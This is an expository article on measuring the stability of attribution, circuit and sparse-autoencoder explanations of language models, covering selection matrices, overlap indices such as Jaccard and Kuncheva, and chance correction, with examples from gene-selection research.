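# Measuring the stability of attribution and feature-selection explanations for language models

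## What it means for an explanation to be stable

Researchers usually explain a language model's output with a short list of items that they claim were mostly responsible for it. These items may be words in the input, connections inside the network, or learned features of its internal activity. An explanation is stable if repeating the same procedure with a small change, such as a new random seed or a fresh sample of data, picks out mostly the same items. Stability is different from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes.

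*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of an unstable explanation. The researchers trained two classifiers to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The classifiers shared an architecture, a dataset and a training schedule, and differed only in the random initial values of their last layers. Both gave a positive label to a sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" whose richer shadings "work as coloring rather than substance". The researchers used a simple gradient method to find the quarter of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a model takes as input) that mattered most to each classifier. For one classifier the six tokens were *substance*, *rather*, *at*, *yarn*, *coloring* and *movie*. For the other they were *heart*, *tly*, *suspense*, *at*, *yarn* and *def* (*def*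 and *tly* together make "deftly"). Only *at* and *yarn* are on both lists.

Someone who saw only the list with *substance* might think the classifier had responded to the reservation at the end of the sentence, while someone who saw only the other list would think it had responded to the praise. Sometimes the lists differ only in order. For a review of "an infectious cultural fable", the two classifiers gave the same five tokens in a different order.

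### Three kinds of explanation

The film-review lists come from an *attribution*, which gives each *candidate* (any item that an explanation could select) a score for how much it contributed to the output. There are many ways to compute these scores for tokens, and five come up repeatedly in work on language models.

- **Attention.** Inside a transformer, the network design behind current language models, each token takes in information from other tokens according to numerical weights. The attention method treats those weights as importance scores.
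- **Leave-one-out.** The analyst deletes one word, runs the model again, and records how far the probability of the original answer falls. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, use it because it needs no access to the model's internals, only $n+1$ queries for a text of $n$ words.
- **LIME.** This method deletes many random groups of words and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficient of each word is its score.
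- **SHAP.** This method also removes groups of tokens, and gives each token a weighted average of the change it makes when it joins the possible groups of other tokens. The score is on the scale of the prediction: in *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), a study of exam questions that may favour one group of test-takers, a value of 0.1 means that the token adds 0.1 to the predicted figure.
- **Integrated gradients.** A gradient measures how steeply the output changes with a small change in the input, and it can be zero at the actual input even for a token that matters. This method therefore moves in steps from an uninformative baseline to the real input and averages the gradients along the way.

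A *circuit* explains a model's behaviour on a task rather than a single output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats a language model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and the MLPs (blocks of ordinary neurons), and the edges carry the output of one node to the input of another. A circuit is the smallest set of edges that still produces the behaviour.

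To find a circuit, the analyst needs pairs of inputs with different correct continuations, such as "The keys on the cabinet" ("are") and "The key on the cabinet" ("is"). The analyst runs the model on the plural sentence, replaces the signal on one edge with the signal from the singular sentence, and measures how much the preference for "are" weakens. Doing this for every edge is slow. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used as a standard test case, has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching is a faster method that uses gradients to estimate all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The analyst then keeps the edges with the largest effects and prunes those that lead nowhere. To test faithfulness, Hanna and colleagues corrupt every edge outside the circuit and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. They looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's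 performance with 1 to 2% of its edges, or roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small.

The third kind of explanation needs a second network. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted, the activity at one token is a vector $x$, and the SAE computes

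$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b.$$

The matrix $W_{enc}$ gives every feature in the dictionary a value, TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{dec}$ rebuilds the activity from what is left. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction, and researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. Gao and colleagues built a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. Stability studies use smaller SAEs because they have to train many of them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time.

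### The selection matrix

These explanations look quite different, but the same table can hold all of them. Call each execution of the procedure a *run*, and let there be $M$ runs and $d$ candidates. The *selection matrix*, which Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, use as the basis for their theory, has one row for each run and one column for each candidate, with a 1 where the run selected the candidate and a 0 elsewhere. Here is the matrix for the film review:

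| | at | heart | movie | def | tly | suspense | yarn | coloring | rather | substance | each other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Selection frequency* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each row adds up to $k$, the number of candidates the run selected (6 here). A column's average is that candidate's *selection frequency*, the share of runs that selected it. If a procedure were perfectly stable, all the rows would be identical, so every frequency would be 0 or 1.

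For circuits, the columns are edges, and most columns contain only zeros. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) produced 330 circuits for one task in GPT-2 small, in which the model must complete a span of years with a later year. Their matrix has 330 rows and 32,491 columns, and only 464 of the columns contain a nonzero entry. The row sums can also differ. When Méloux and colleagues varied the search settings on a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits for this task had between 10 and 33 edges. This matters because some stability indices work only when $k$ is constant.

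SAE features fit the matrix easily as long as the SAE stays fixed. If an analyst rewords an input and records which features are active at its last token, each row has 64 ones among 16,384 columns. Retraining the SAE misaligns the columns because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 12 in the next. Gerasimov and colleagues rebuild the columns by matching features across SAEs. They train 96 SAEs, use the features of one as the columns, and in effect write a 1 wherever another SAE has a feature that points in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The column average is then the share of the other 95 SAEs that have a match for the feature. These rows do not add up to 64, since they record which features exist in a dictionary rather than which are active on some text.

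The typical sizes are far apart:

| Explanation | Candidates ($d$) | Selected ($k$) | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of a short sentence | about 20 | 5 or 6 | 25–30% |
| Circuit in GPT-2 small | 32,491 edges | about 325–650 | 1–2% |
| SAE features active at one token | 16,384 | 64 | 0.4% |

### Scores, rankings and subsets

The matrix records only which candidates were selected, but most of the procedures above start with more information than that. Working mainly with medical data, Kalousis, Prados and Hilario (2007) distinguish three forms of output in *Stability of feature selection algorithms*: a score for every candidate, a ranking of the candidates, or a subset of them. Sorting the scores gives a ranking, and cutting the ranking off at some point gives a subset, but neither step can be reversed.

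The measured stability of an explanation can depend on whether it takes the form of scores, a ranking or a subset. In the "infectious cultural fable" review, the two classifiers agree perfectly on the subset but rather poorly on the ranking, since *fable* comes first for one and fourth for the other. Kalousis and colleagues found a larger difference in colon cancer data. They applied a single algorithm, which scores genes by how much each one reveals about whether tissue is healthy, and measured its stability in three ways, with 1 meaning perfect agreement in each. Stability was 0.76 for the scores, 0.49 for the top ten genes and 0.11 for the ranking. Part of the reason may be that many of the 2,000 genes in the dataset are nearly tied, so they can swap places in the ranking with hardly any change in their scores.

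### What changes between runs

A stability figure also means nothing until one knows what the analyst changed from run to run. There are five usual choices.

The analyst can draw new data. Méloux and colleagues rebuilt their circuits on 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by drawing examples at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed.

The analyst can instead change the seed of the training run, which produces a new model to explain. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a classifier for each dataset, each with a different seed. They explained the copies with a method that involves no randomness, so any difference between the explanations had to come from training. Studies differ in what the seed controls. In their set-up, it controls the order of the training examples, the neurons that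 training switches off at random, and the starting values of the final layer. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the seed sets only the starting values, and the data arrive in the same order every time. Because retraining takes a lot of compute, some experiments approximate it. One experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses ten copies of a single model with a little random noise added to their attention weights.

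Some explanation methods are themselves random. A sentence of 20 tokens has over a million possible groups of tokens, too many to try, so SHAP and LIME use a random sample. Two runs on the same model and sentence can therefore disagree. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients do not use random sampling, so their results do not vary in this way.

A fourth option is to change the wording of the input. Zhang and colleagues swapped neighbouring letters, deleted and shuffled words, substituted synonyms, and translated texts into German and back. They fixed all random seeds and made the models answer deterministically, so only the wording changed.

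Finally, the analyst has to choose settings, such as how many candidates to keep, which baseline to use for integrated gradients, and whether to combine an edge's scores across examples by their sum or their median. Two competent analysts can easily choose differently, even though nothing about these choices is random.

A comparison by Méloux and colleagues shows how much measured stability depends on what is varied. They looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify who received something in a short story. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between circuits was 0.67 when they resampled the data and 0.89 when they paraphrased the prompts, and a paper could report either number as the method's stability.

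The five choices also test different things. If only SHAP's random sample changes, the model and the input stay the same, so any disagreement comes from the explanation method. If the training seed changes, there are two models, and a faithful explanation of each might have to differ. Zafar and colleagues and Loncour and colleagues try to limit this problem by comparing explanations only on texts where the models give the same answer. This is a sensible precaution, but two models can reach the same answer in different ways.

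### Where the problem came from

Biologists ran into this problem in the early 2000s, when several groups used microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, to find genes whose activity predicts how a breast cancer will develop. The gene sets they found predicted well but had very little in common. A list of 456 genes and another of 231 shared only 17, and the longer list shared only 2 with the set from a third study.

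Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, showed that the studies' different patients, chips and methods were not the whole explanation. They took the data of a single study, with 96 patients and 5,852 usable genes, and applied that study's own method. They ranked the genes by their correlation with whether the patient stayed free of metastases for five years, then built a predictor from the top 70. Predictors built from the next 70 genes, and from the genes ranked 701 to 770, did just as well. In all, they found seven alternative sets that matched the original.

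The top 70 genes also changed with the choice of patients. Repeatedly choosing 77 of the 96 patients produced top-70 lists that shared 33.7 genes on average, even though any two groups had at least 58 patients in common. Drawing the 77 with repeats, to imitate independent groups of patients, lowered the average to 12.2. Both procedures count as "resampling the data", but their results differ by a factor of nearly three. The lists varied because many genes had similar correlations with the outcome. About 1,234 genes had a detectable correlation, and those of the leading genes lay between about 0.3 and 0.5. With 77 patients, each correlation carried noise of about 0.1, so a slightly different group of patients was enough to change the order.

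This hardly matters for prediction, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which genes a drug should target. Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded that being in the top 70 did not make a gene a main candidate. The same may well be true of words in a text. Zafar and colleagues suggest that attributions shift partly because several words in a review can be evidence for the same verdict.

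Kalousis and colleagues, whose work on the subject first appeared at a conference in 2005, generalized the biologists' problem by defining the stability of a selection algorithm as "the robustness of the feature preferences it produces to differences in ..." drawn from the same distribution. Their motive was practical, since laboratories spend years following up the genes an algorithm selects and do not trust a list that changes with every new sample. Nogueira and colleagues later widened the definition to include the algorithm's own randomness, and work on language models has extended it to rewordings and changes in settings.

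Researchers have found it harder to agree on how to measure stability. In early 2018 Nogueira and colleagues counted at least 15 measures in use, and much of the disagreement is between five views about what to measure. The simplest is to report how far the selected sets overlap, which for the film review means two shared tokens out of ten distinct ones. Critics reply that random lists overlap too. *Overlapping Probabilities of Top Ranking Gene Lists*, by Fury, Batliwalla and colleagues, gives a formula by which two random picks of six tokens from twenty share 1.8 on average, so the film-review lists agree about as well as chance. Others think that sets discard too much information, and compare the full rankings or scores. Researchers who deal with redundant candidates, such as genes that rise and fall together, would count two runs as agreeing when they select different members of the same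 group. The fifth view is that one should make the list more stable rather than measure its stability, by keeping only the candidates that appear in a large share of subsamples, which statisticians call stability selection.

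## Reporting plain overlap between the selected sets

The simplest way to report stability is to count the candidates that two runs share and express the count as a fraction. Many researchers report only this fraction, for good reasons.

A plain overlap score usually needs only the two lists, which are enough to show, for example, that two sets of five tokens share three. More elaborate indices also need $d$, the number of candidates, which is often a matter of convention. Analysts may differ, for instance, on whether to count punctuation marks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) names eight choices that go into finding a circuit, including how finely to divide the model into parts, and a finer division means more candidate edges. The elaborate indices also need a null model (a description of what random selection would look like), and competent people may disagree about which one to use.

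Plain overlap is also a standard measure in published work. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes two measures for comparing subsets as the most widely accepted: the Jaccard index, which is plain overlap, and Kuncheva's index, which rescales overlap so that random selection scores about 0. Circuit studies mostly use Jaccard. Méloux and colleagues report it, as do *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) and, for image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026). A researcher who reports only other measures can't compare their results directly with these studies.

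### Four ways to scale the same count

Suppose that two runs of SHAP on a 20-token sentence each return a top five, and that three tokens appear on both lists. Let $a$ and $b$ be the sizes of the two sets and $r$ the number of candidates they share. Four measures are in regular use:

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | $r/(a+b-r)$ | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| Dice index | $2r/(a+b)$ | 6/10 = 0.60 |
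| Percentage of overlap | $r/a$ | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Relative Hamming similarity | $1-(a+b-2r)/d$ | 1 − 4/20 = 0.80 |

The Jaccard index divides by the size of the union, which here is the seven distinct tokens on the two lists. The percentage of overlap began as the "Percentage of Overlapping Genes", according to the review *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010). When the two sets differ in size, the percentage depends on which set's size is the divisor, so analysts average the two values.

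Unlike the other overlap measures, Hamming similarity needs the number of candidates $d$ and counts every candidate that both runs left out as agreement. It is therefore close to useless for sparse explanations. Two 400-edge circuits in GPT-2 small with no edge in common would score 0.975.

For a single pair of sets, Jaccard and Dice carry the same information. If $J$ is the Jaccard index and $D$ the Dice index, then

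$$D = \frac{2J}{1+J}, \qquad J = \frac{D}{2-D}.$$

So 0.43 and 0.60 describe the same overlap on two scales, and the Jaccard figure is always lower except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. Anyone comparing numbers from two papers has to check which index each paper used.

With more than two runs, the usual practice is to score every pair and take the mean:

$$\bar{J} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} J(S_i, S_j),$$

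where $S_i$ is the set that run $i$ selected. The number of pairs grows quickly: the 125 circuits in one of Méloux and colleagues' experiments make 7,750 of them. The conversion between Jaccard and Dice does not survive the averaging. If half the pairs score 0 and the other half score 1, both means are 0.5, whereas the formula would turn a Jaccard index of 0.5 into a Dice index of 0.67.

### What practitioners look for

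The same count has other names in work on explanations. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered images too slightly for a person to notice and without changing the model's label, but still got very different explanations. One of their two measures was "top-k intersection", the number of pixels that were among the $k$ most important both before and after the change.

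Most later work on attributions cites the version in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about what they look at in an explanation. Twenty-one called the set of top features "the most critical piece of information", and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen also cared about direction, meaning whether a feature counts for or against the prediction. One of them described two explanations of the same loan denial, in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other. Eighteen paid close attention to the order of the top features.

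Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, two of which measure plain overlap. *Feature agreement* is the number of features that appear in both top-$k$ sets, divided by $k$. *Sign agreement* counts a shared feature only if its score has the same sign in both explanations. In the SHAP example, feature agreement is 0.6. If one of the three shared tokens has a positive score in one run and a negative score in the other, sign agreement is 0.4.

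Both sets have $k$ members, so feature agreement equals the Dice index and the percentage of overlap. The formula was therefore not new, but Krishna and colleagues added evidence that people who use explanations look at roughly what it measures. There is no such evidence for the more elaborate indices. The evidence comes from a slightly different problem, since the interviewees were comparing different methods applied to one prediction. Almost all of them (24 of 25) refused to compare raw scores because LIME and SHAP put their scores on different scales. That objection does not apply when the two runs use the same method.

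Other researchers soon adopted these measures. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, used feature agreement to compare explanations of machine-written summaries. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks with a penalty for disagreement between two explanation methods, then used all six measures to check that agreement had risen. But agreement can be easy to raise without improving the explanations. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* points out that a method could get a perfect Jaccard score by returning the same circuit for every task, and therefore checks faithfulness alongside overlap, which is also necessary when using corrected indices.

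### Sets of different sizes

The Jaccard index of two sets cannot exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. If a 200-edge circuit contains every edge of a 100-edge circuit, their index is 100/200 = 0.5. The maximum for Dice is somewhat higher, 0.67 in this case. The smallest and largest of Méloux and colleagues' Llama circuits have 10 and 33 edges, so their Jaccard index could not have exceeded about 0.30, even if the larger had contained the smaller.

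Differences in size also lower the Jaccard index between real circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections, then compares the resulting circuits across three random seeds. Besides the Jaccard index, it reports *containment*, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger. On the task of identifying who received something, the median containment was 0.93 but the median Jaccard index was only 0.53. If both medians described one pair, the larger circuit would have about 1.7 times as many edges as the smaller, and the highest possible Jaccard index would be 0.59. The difference in size would then account for most of the gap between 0.53 and 1. Which task has the more stable circuits also depends on the measure, since subject–verb agreement had lower containment (0.89) but a higher Jaccard index (0.68).

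Researchers sometimes use the ceiling to defend a low score. *An Exploratory Six-Probe Blood RNA Signature for Predicting 12-Month Cognitive Decline* (2026) selected gene probes at a looser and a stricter statistical threshold and got a Jaccard index of 0.214 between the two sets. It argues that a stricter threshold shrinks the set, which lowers the index even if the core probes stay, and six probes did stay in all four runs. This may well be right, but the index alone can't show whether it is, because a score of 0.214 can come from a small set inside another nearly five times its size or from two equal sets that share only 35% of their members. Reporting the set sizes and the containment would distinguish these cases. Containment can't replace Jaccard, though, because a run that selects nearly everything will contain almost any other run's set.

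### The choice of k

Fixing $k$ removes the problem of unequal sizes but leaves the analyst to choose a value. Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, gives two hypothetical rankings of ten features. One begins 9, 7, 2, 1, 3 and continues 10, 8, 4, 5, 6, while the other runs 3, 7, 9, 10, 2, 4, 8, 6, 1, 5. Cutting both off at the same point gives these scores:

| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
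|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Jaccard | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Feature agreement | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Hamming | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The same two rankings give a Jaccard index of 0.33 when the top four features are kept and 0.67 when the top five are kept. Some of this change is informative, since the rankings do diverge at the fourth place. But the index also tends to rise as more features are kept, partly because two lists that each contain nearly every candidate have to overlap.

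Krishna and colleagues computed feature agreement with $k = 5$ on a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three members, so the score could not fall below 0.6, which would be a moderately good result for a 20-token sentence.

Near-ties distort overlap scores even when $k$ is small. In *Fuzzy Jaccard Index*, Petković, Škrlj and colleagues (2020) built two rankings of ten items that are identical except that first and second place are swapped, third and fourth are swapped, and so on. The Jaccard index is 0 at $k=1$, 1 at $k=2$ and 0.5 at $k=3$. Attributions often contain near-ties, so the score at a single value of $k$ can make a method look much better or worse than it is.

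Varying sentence lengths add a further difficulty for work on text. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that agreement on tokens generally rises as $k$ approaches the length of the sentence, and criticised earlier comparisons for ignoring this. It proposes choosing $k$ separately for each explanation, based on the pattern of its scores. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) describes such a rule, which selects a token if its score is high both relative to its neighbours and for the whole text. This is a sensible way to find the tokens that matter, but the two sets can then differ in size, which again limits how much they can overlap.

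It is better to plot the score over a range of $k$, so that readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the cut-off. Petković and colleagues also summarise the curve by the area under it, which is convenient for comparing many pairs of rankings. However, even two exactly opposite rankings have an area of about 0.25 under the Jaccard curve when the lists are long, so an area of 0.3 is a very poor score.

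### What an average over pairs leaves out

The mean Jaccard index can be the same for procedures whose runs overlap in different ways. In a small selection matrix that Nogueira and colleagues use for a different purpose, four runs each select two candidates. Two runs select A and B, and the other two select C and D. A second, hypothetical procedure has four runs that select A and B, A and C, A and D, and A and E. The mean is 1/3 for both procedures, but two runs of the first select either identical sets or disjoint ones, while any two runs of the second share only A.

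The first procedure alternates between two explanations that have nothing in common, and each would look perfectly stable to someone who saw only the runs that produced it. A user of this procedure should ask why there are two answers. The second procedure always finds A and fills the remaining place differently every time, so its user can rely on A. Selection frequencies show the difference. They are 0.5 for each of A to D in the first case, and 1 for A and 0.25 for each of the others in the second. A heatmap with one cell per pair of runs would also show it, with two solid blocks for the first procedure and an even grey for the second. Either is easy to add to a report. Méloux and colleagues print such a heatmap for their 125 circuits, and *Seeing Through Circuits* gives edge frequencies next to its mean scores.

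The number of pairs can also make the mean score look more precise than it is. Twenty runs give 190 pairs, but each run appears in 19 of them, so one unusual run shifts 19 scores together. If nine of ten runs select identical sets and the tenth selects a set with no overlap, 36 of the 45 pairs score 1 and 9 score 0, for a mean of 0.8. Treating the 45 scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.06. The jackknife method, which leaves out one run at a time and measures how far the mean moves, gives 0.2, more than three times as much. The larger figure is the better estimate because all the disagreement comes from a single run.

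Resampling should therefore draw whole runs, or whatever larger groups the scores come from. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), which measures how much AI product recommendations change when a user rewords a request, resamples whole groups of related prompts for this reason. For rewordings that add a constraint, it reports a mean Jaccard index of 0.135, with an interval from 0.098 to 0.175.

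### When raw overlap is enough

Defenders of plain overlap can answer the complaint about random lists by arguing that chance overlap often doesn't affect a comparison. If two methods each select $k$ of the same $d$ candidates, the expected overlap under random selection is the same for both, so subtracting it doesn't change which method has the higher score.

A theorem of Nogueira and colleagues makes the reply more exact. When every run selects $k$ candidates, the mean number shared by a pair of runs is

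$$k - \sum_{f=1}^{d} s_f^2, \qquad s_f^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat{p}_f(1-\hat{p}_f),$$

where $\hat{p}_f$ is the selection frequency of candidate $f$. With $k$ and $d$ fixed, mean feature agreement and the mean of Kuncheva's index are both straight-line functions of this number, so they rank any two methods identically. The Jaccard index follows a curve instead, and its mean can rank them differently. The two procedures above are an example: they tie on Jaccard, but the mean number shared is 2/3 for the first and 1 for the second, so feature agreement and Kuncheva's index both put the second ahead. Someone who wants to rely on the defenders' reply should report feature agreement rather than Jaccard.

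Correcting for chance overlap does not change which of two methods scores higher when each picks the top five tokens of the same sentence. It can change the ranking when scores are averaged over many sentences, even if both methods explain the same ones. The correction enlarges differences more in short sentences than in long ones, so a method that does well on short sentences can have the lower average before correction and the higher one after.

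If $k$ varies, the guarantee no longer holds, though the indices may still agree in practice. Bommert, Rahnenführer and Lang (2017), in *A Multicriteria Approach to Find Predictive and Sparse Models*, tried 12,000 configurations of gene-selection methods on each of three cancer datasets and scored their stability with a wide range of indices. For configurations that selected few genes, corrected and uncorrected indices gave very similar results, which is encouraging for circuits that contain 1 or 2% of a model's edges. The indices disagreed when the selections were large. In a search for accurate, small and stable models on data with 10,935 genes, Bommert and colleagues compared the Jaccard index with three indices that correct for chance or for large selections. Only the Jaccard index placed configurations with very large selections among the best trade-offs, and 20 of these kept more than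 8,800 genes on average. Two lists that each contain 80% of the genes must share at least 60% of all the genes, regardless of how they were selected.

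## Correcting the overlap for chance

A chance-corrected index subtracts the overlap expected between random lists from the observed overlap and rescales what is left.

### How much two random lists share

Suppose that one run selects $k$ of the $d$ candidates, and that a second run picks $k$ at random, with every set of that size equally likely. Each of the second run's picks has a probability of $k/d$ of being on the first list. With $k$ picks, the expected number of shared candidates is

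$$k \times \frac{k}{d} = \frac{k^2}{d}.$$

Two top-five lists chosen at random from a 20-token sentence share 1.25 tokens on average, and two from a 250-token passage share 0.1. If the sets have different sizes $a$ and $b$, the expected overlap is $ab/d$, where $d$ is the number of tokens.

The number shared follows the hypergeometric distribution, which Fury and colleagues derive by counting. The probability of exactly $r$ shared candidates is

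$$P(r) = \binom{k}{r}\binom{d-k}{k-r} \Big/ \binom{d}{k}.$$

The numerator counts the ways to draw $r$ candidates from the first list and the other $k-r$ from outside it, and the denominator counts all sets of size $k$. With five tokens drawn from 20, random lists share no tokens 19% of the time, one 44%, two 29%, and three or more 7%. With five drawn from 250, they share three or more about once in 26,000 pairs. The two classifiers' lists for the film review shared two tokens. If the sentence has 20 tokens, 61% of random pairs of six-token lists would share at least that many.

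The expected overlap also gives a rough value for the Jaccard index of two random sets. Putting $k^2/d$ in place of $r$ in $r/(2k-r)$ gives

$$\frac{k^2/d}{2k-k^2/d} = \frac{k}{2d-k}.$$

This shortcut takes a ratio of expectations, which is slightly lower than the expected ratio because the Jaccard index rises at an increasing rate as $r$ grows. For five tokens chosen from 20, the shortcut gives 0.143, while averaging the index over the probabilities above gives 0.155. For a 400-edge circuit in GPT-2 small, the shortcut gives about 0.006, so chance explains almost none of the overlap between circuits of that size.

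A stability index has to express how much lists agree, and the probability of their overlap is a poor measure of this because it also depends on the length of the lists. Fury and colleagues showed this by ranking 22,283 gene probes by how strongly each differed between patients and healthy people, separately for three autoimmune diseases, and comparing the top of each ranking with the others. The p-value (the chance that random lists would share at least as many genes) changed greatly with the length of the lists, even between 10 and 500 genes. Longer lists provide more evidence that an overlap is real, so a weak but genuine agreement can have a tiny p-value.

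### Kuncheva's index

Kuncheva starts from a general form that accepts any estimate of the overlap expected by chance:

$$\frac{\text{observed overlap} - \text{expected overlap}}{\text{maximum overlap} - \text{expected overlap}}.$$

Two sets of size $k$ can share at most $k$ candidates, so the index is

$$I = \frac{r - k^2/d}{k - k^2/d} = \frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)}.$$

Identical sets score 1, and random sets score 0 on average. Sets that overlap less than expected by chance score below 0, but the index reaches −1 only when each run selects half the candidates and the two selections have none in common. Two disjoint top-five lists from 20 tokens score −0.33.

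In Kuncheva's own example, the two hypothetical rankings of ten features from the previous section have two features in common among their top three. The index is $(2 \times 10 - 3^2)/(3 \times 7) = 11/21$, or 0.52. Here it is for every cut-off:

| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Jaccard | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
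| Kuncheva | −0.11 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.38 | −0.11 |

Both indices fall at $k=4$, but they differ on the right-hand side of the table. The Jaccard index is highest at $k=9$. Kuncheva's index is negative there because the two sets share only eight features, the minimum for two sets of nine chosen from ten. Kuncheva also generated ten random rankings and averaged each index over all the pairs. Only the corrected index stayed near 0 at every cut-off. The Jaccard index rose with $k$, and Hamming similarity was high for both small and large sets.

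A rearrangement makes it easier to see what the correction does:

$$I = 1 - \frac{1-r/k}{1-k/d}.$$

Kuncheva's index divides the share of each list that is missing from the other by $1-k/d$, then subtracts the result from 1. If two top-five lists share three tokens, the missing share is 0.4. The index is then $1 - 0.4/0.75 = 0.47$ for a 20-token sentence and $1 - 0.4/0.98 = 0.59$ for a 250-token passage. The Jaccard index is 0.43 in both cases, although three matches are much less likely by chance among 250 tokens than among 20. As $d$ grows, Kuncheva's index approaches plain feature agreement, which is 0.60 here. The correction matters most when there are few candidates. In Krishna and colleagues' dataset with seven features, any two top-five lists must share at least three features. Two lists that share exactly three have a feature agreement of 0.6 but a Kuncheva index of −0.4.

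### Five requirements, and the indices that fail them

Kuncheva's index works only if every run selects the same number of candidates. Several researchers tried to extend it to sets of different sizes, and by 2018 there were so many indices that people could simply report whichever made their method look best. Nogueira and colleagues responded with five properties that they think any stability measure should have:

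1. **Fully defined.** The measure works for any collection of sets, including sets of different sizes.
2. **Strict monotonicity.** It falls as the variances $s_f^2$ of the candidates' selection rise. By the theorem in the previous section, lower total variance means that pairs of runs share more candidates, for a given average set size.
3. **Bounds.** Its limits do not depend on $d$ or $k$.
4. **Maximum.** It reaches its highest value if all the sets are identical, and only then.
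5. **Correction for chance.** Its expected value under random selection is constant.

For the fifth property they need a null model for sets of unequal size. They keep each run's number of selections as it is and assume that all sets of that size are equally likely. None of the 15 existing measures passed all five tests. Nine of the 15 average a score over pairs of runs:

| Measure | Property it fails |
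|---|---|
| Hamming, Jaccard, Dice, Ochiai, percentage of overlap | Correction for chance |
| Kuncheva | Fully defined |
| Lustgarten | Maximum |
| Wald | Bounds, maximum |
| nPOG (a corrected percentage of overlap) | Bounds |

The extensions by Lustgarten and Wald show how hard it is to repair one flaw without adding another. Both subtract the expected overlap $ab/d$ from $r$, and they differ only in what they divide by:

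$$\text{Lustgarten} = \frac{r - ab/d}{\min(a,b) - \max(0,\,a+b-d)}, \qquad \text{Wald} = \frac{r-ab/d}{\min(a,b) - ab/d}.$$

Lustgarten's denominator is the largest possible overlap minus the smallest. This keeps the score between −1 and 1, but identical sets no longer score 1. Two identical lists of five tokens score 0.75 if the sentence has 20 tokens and 0.5 if it has ten. Wald's denominator is the largest possible overlap minus the expected overlap, so identical sets do score 1, but so does any set paired with a larger set that contains it. In a 20-token sentence, a single token scores 1 against a list of 19 that includes it and −19 against the list of 19 that omits it. In general, the minimum is $1-d$.

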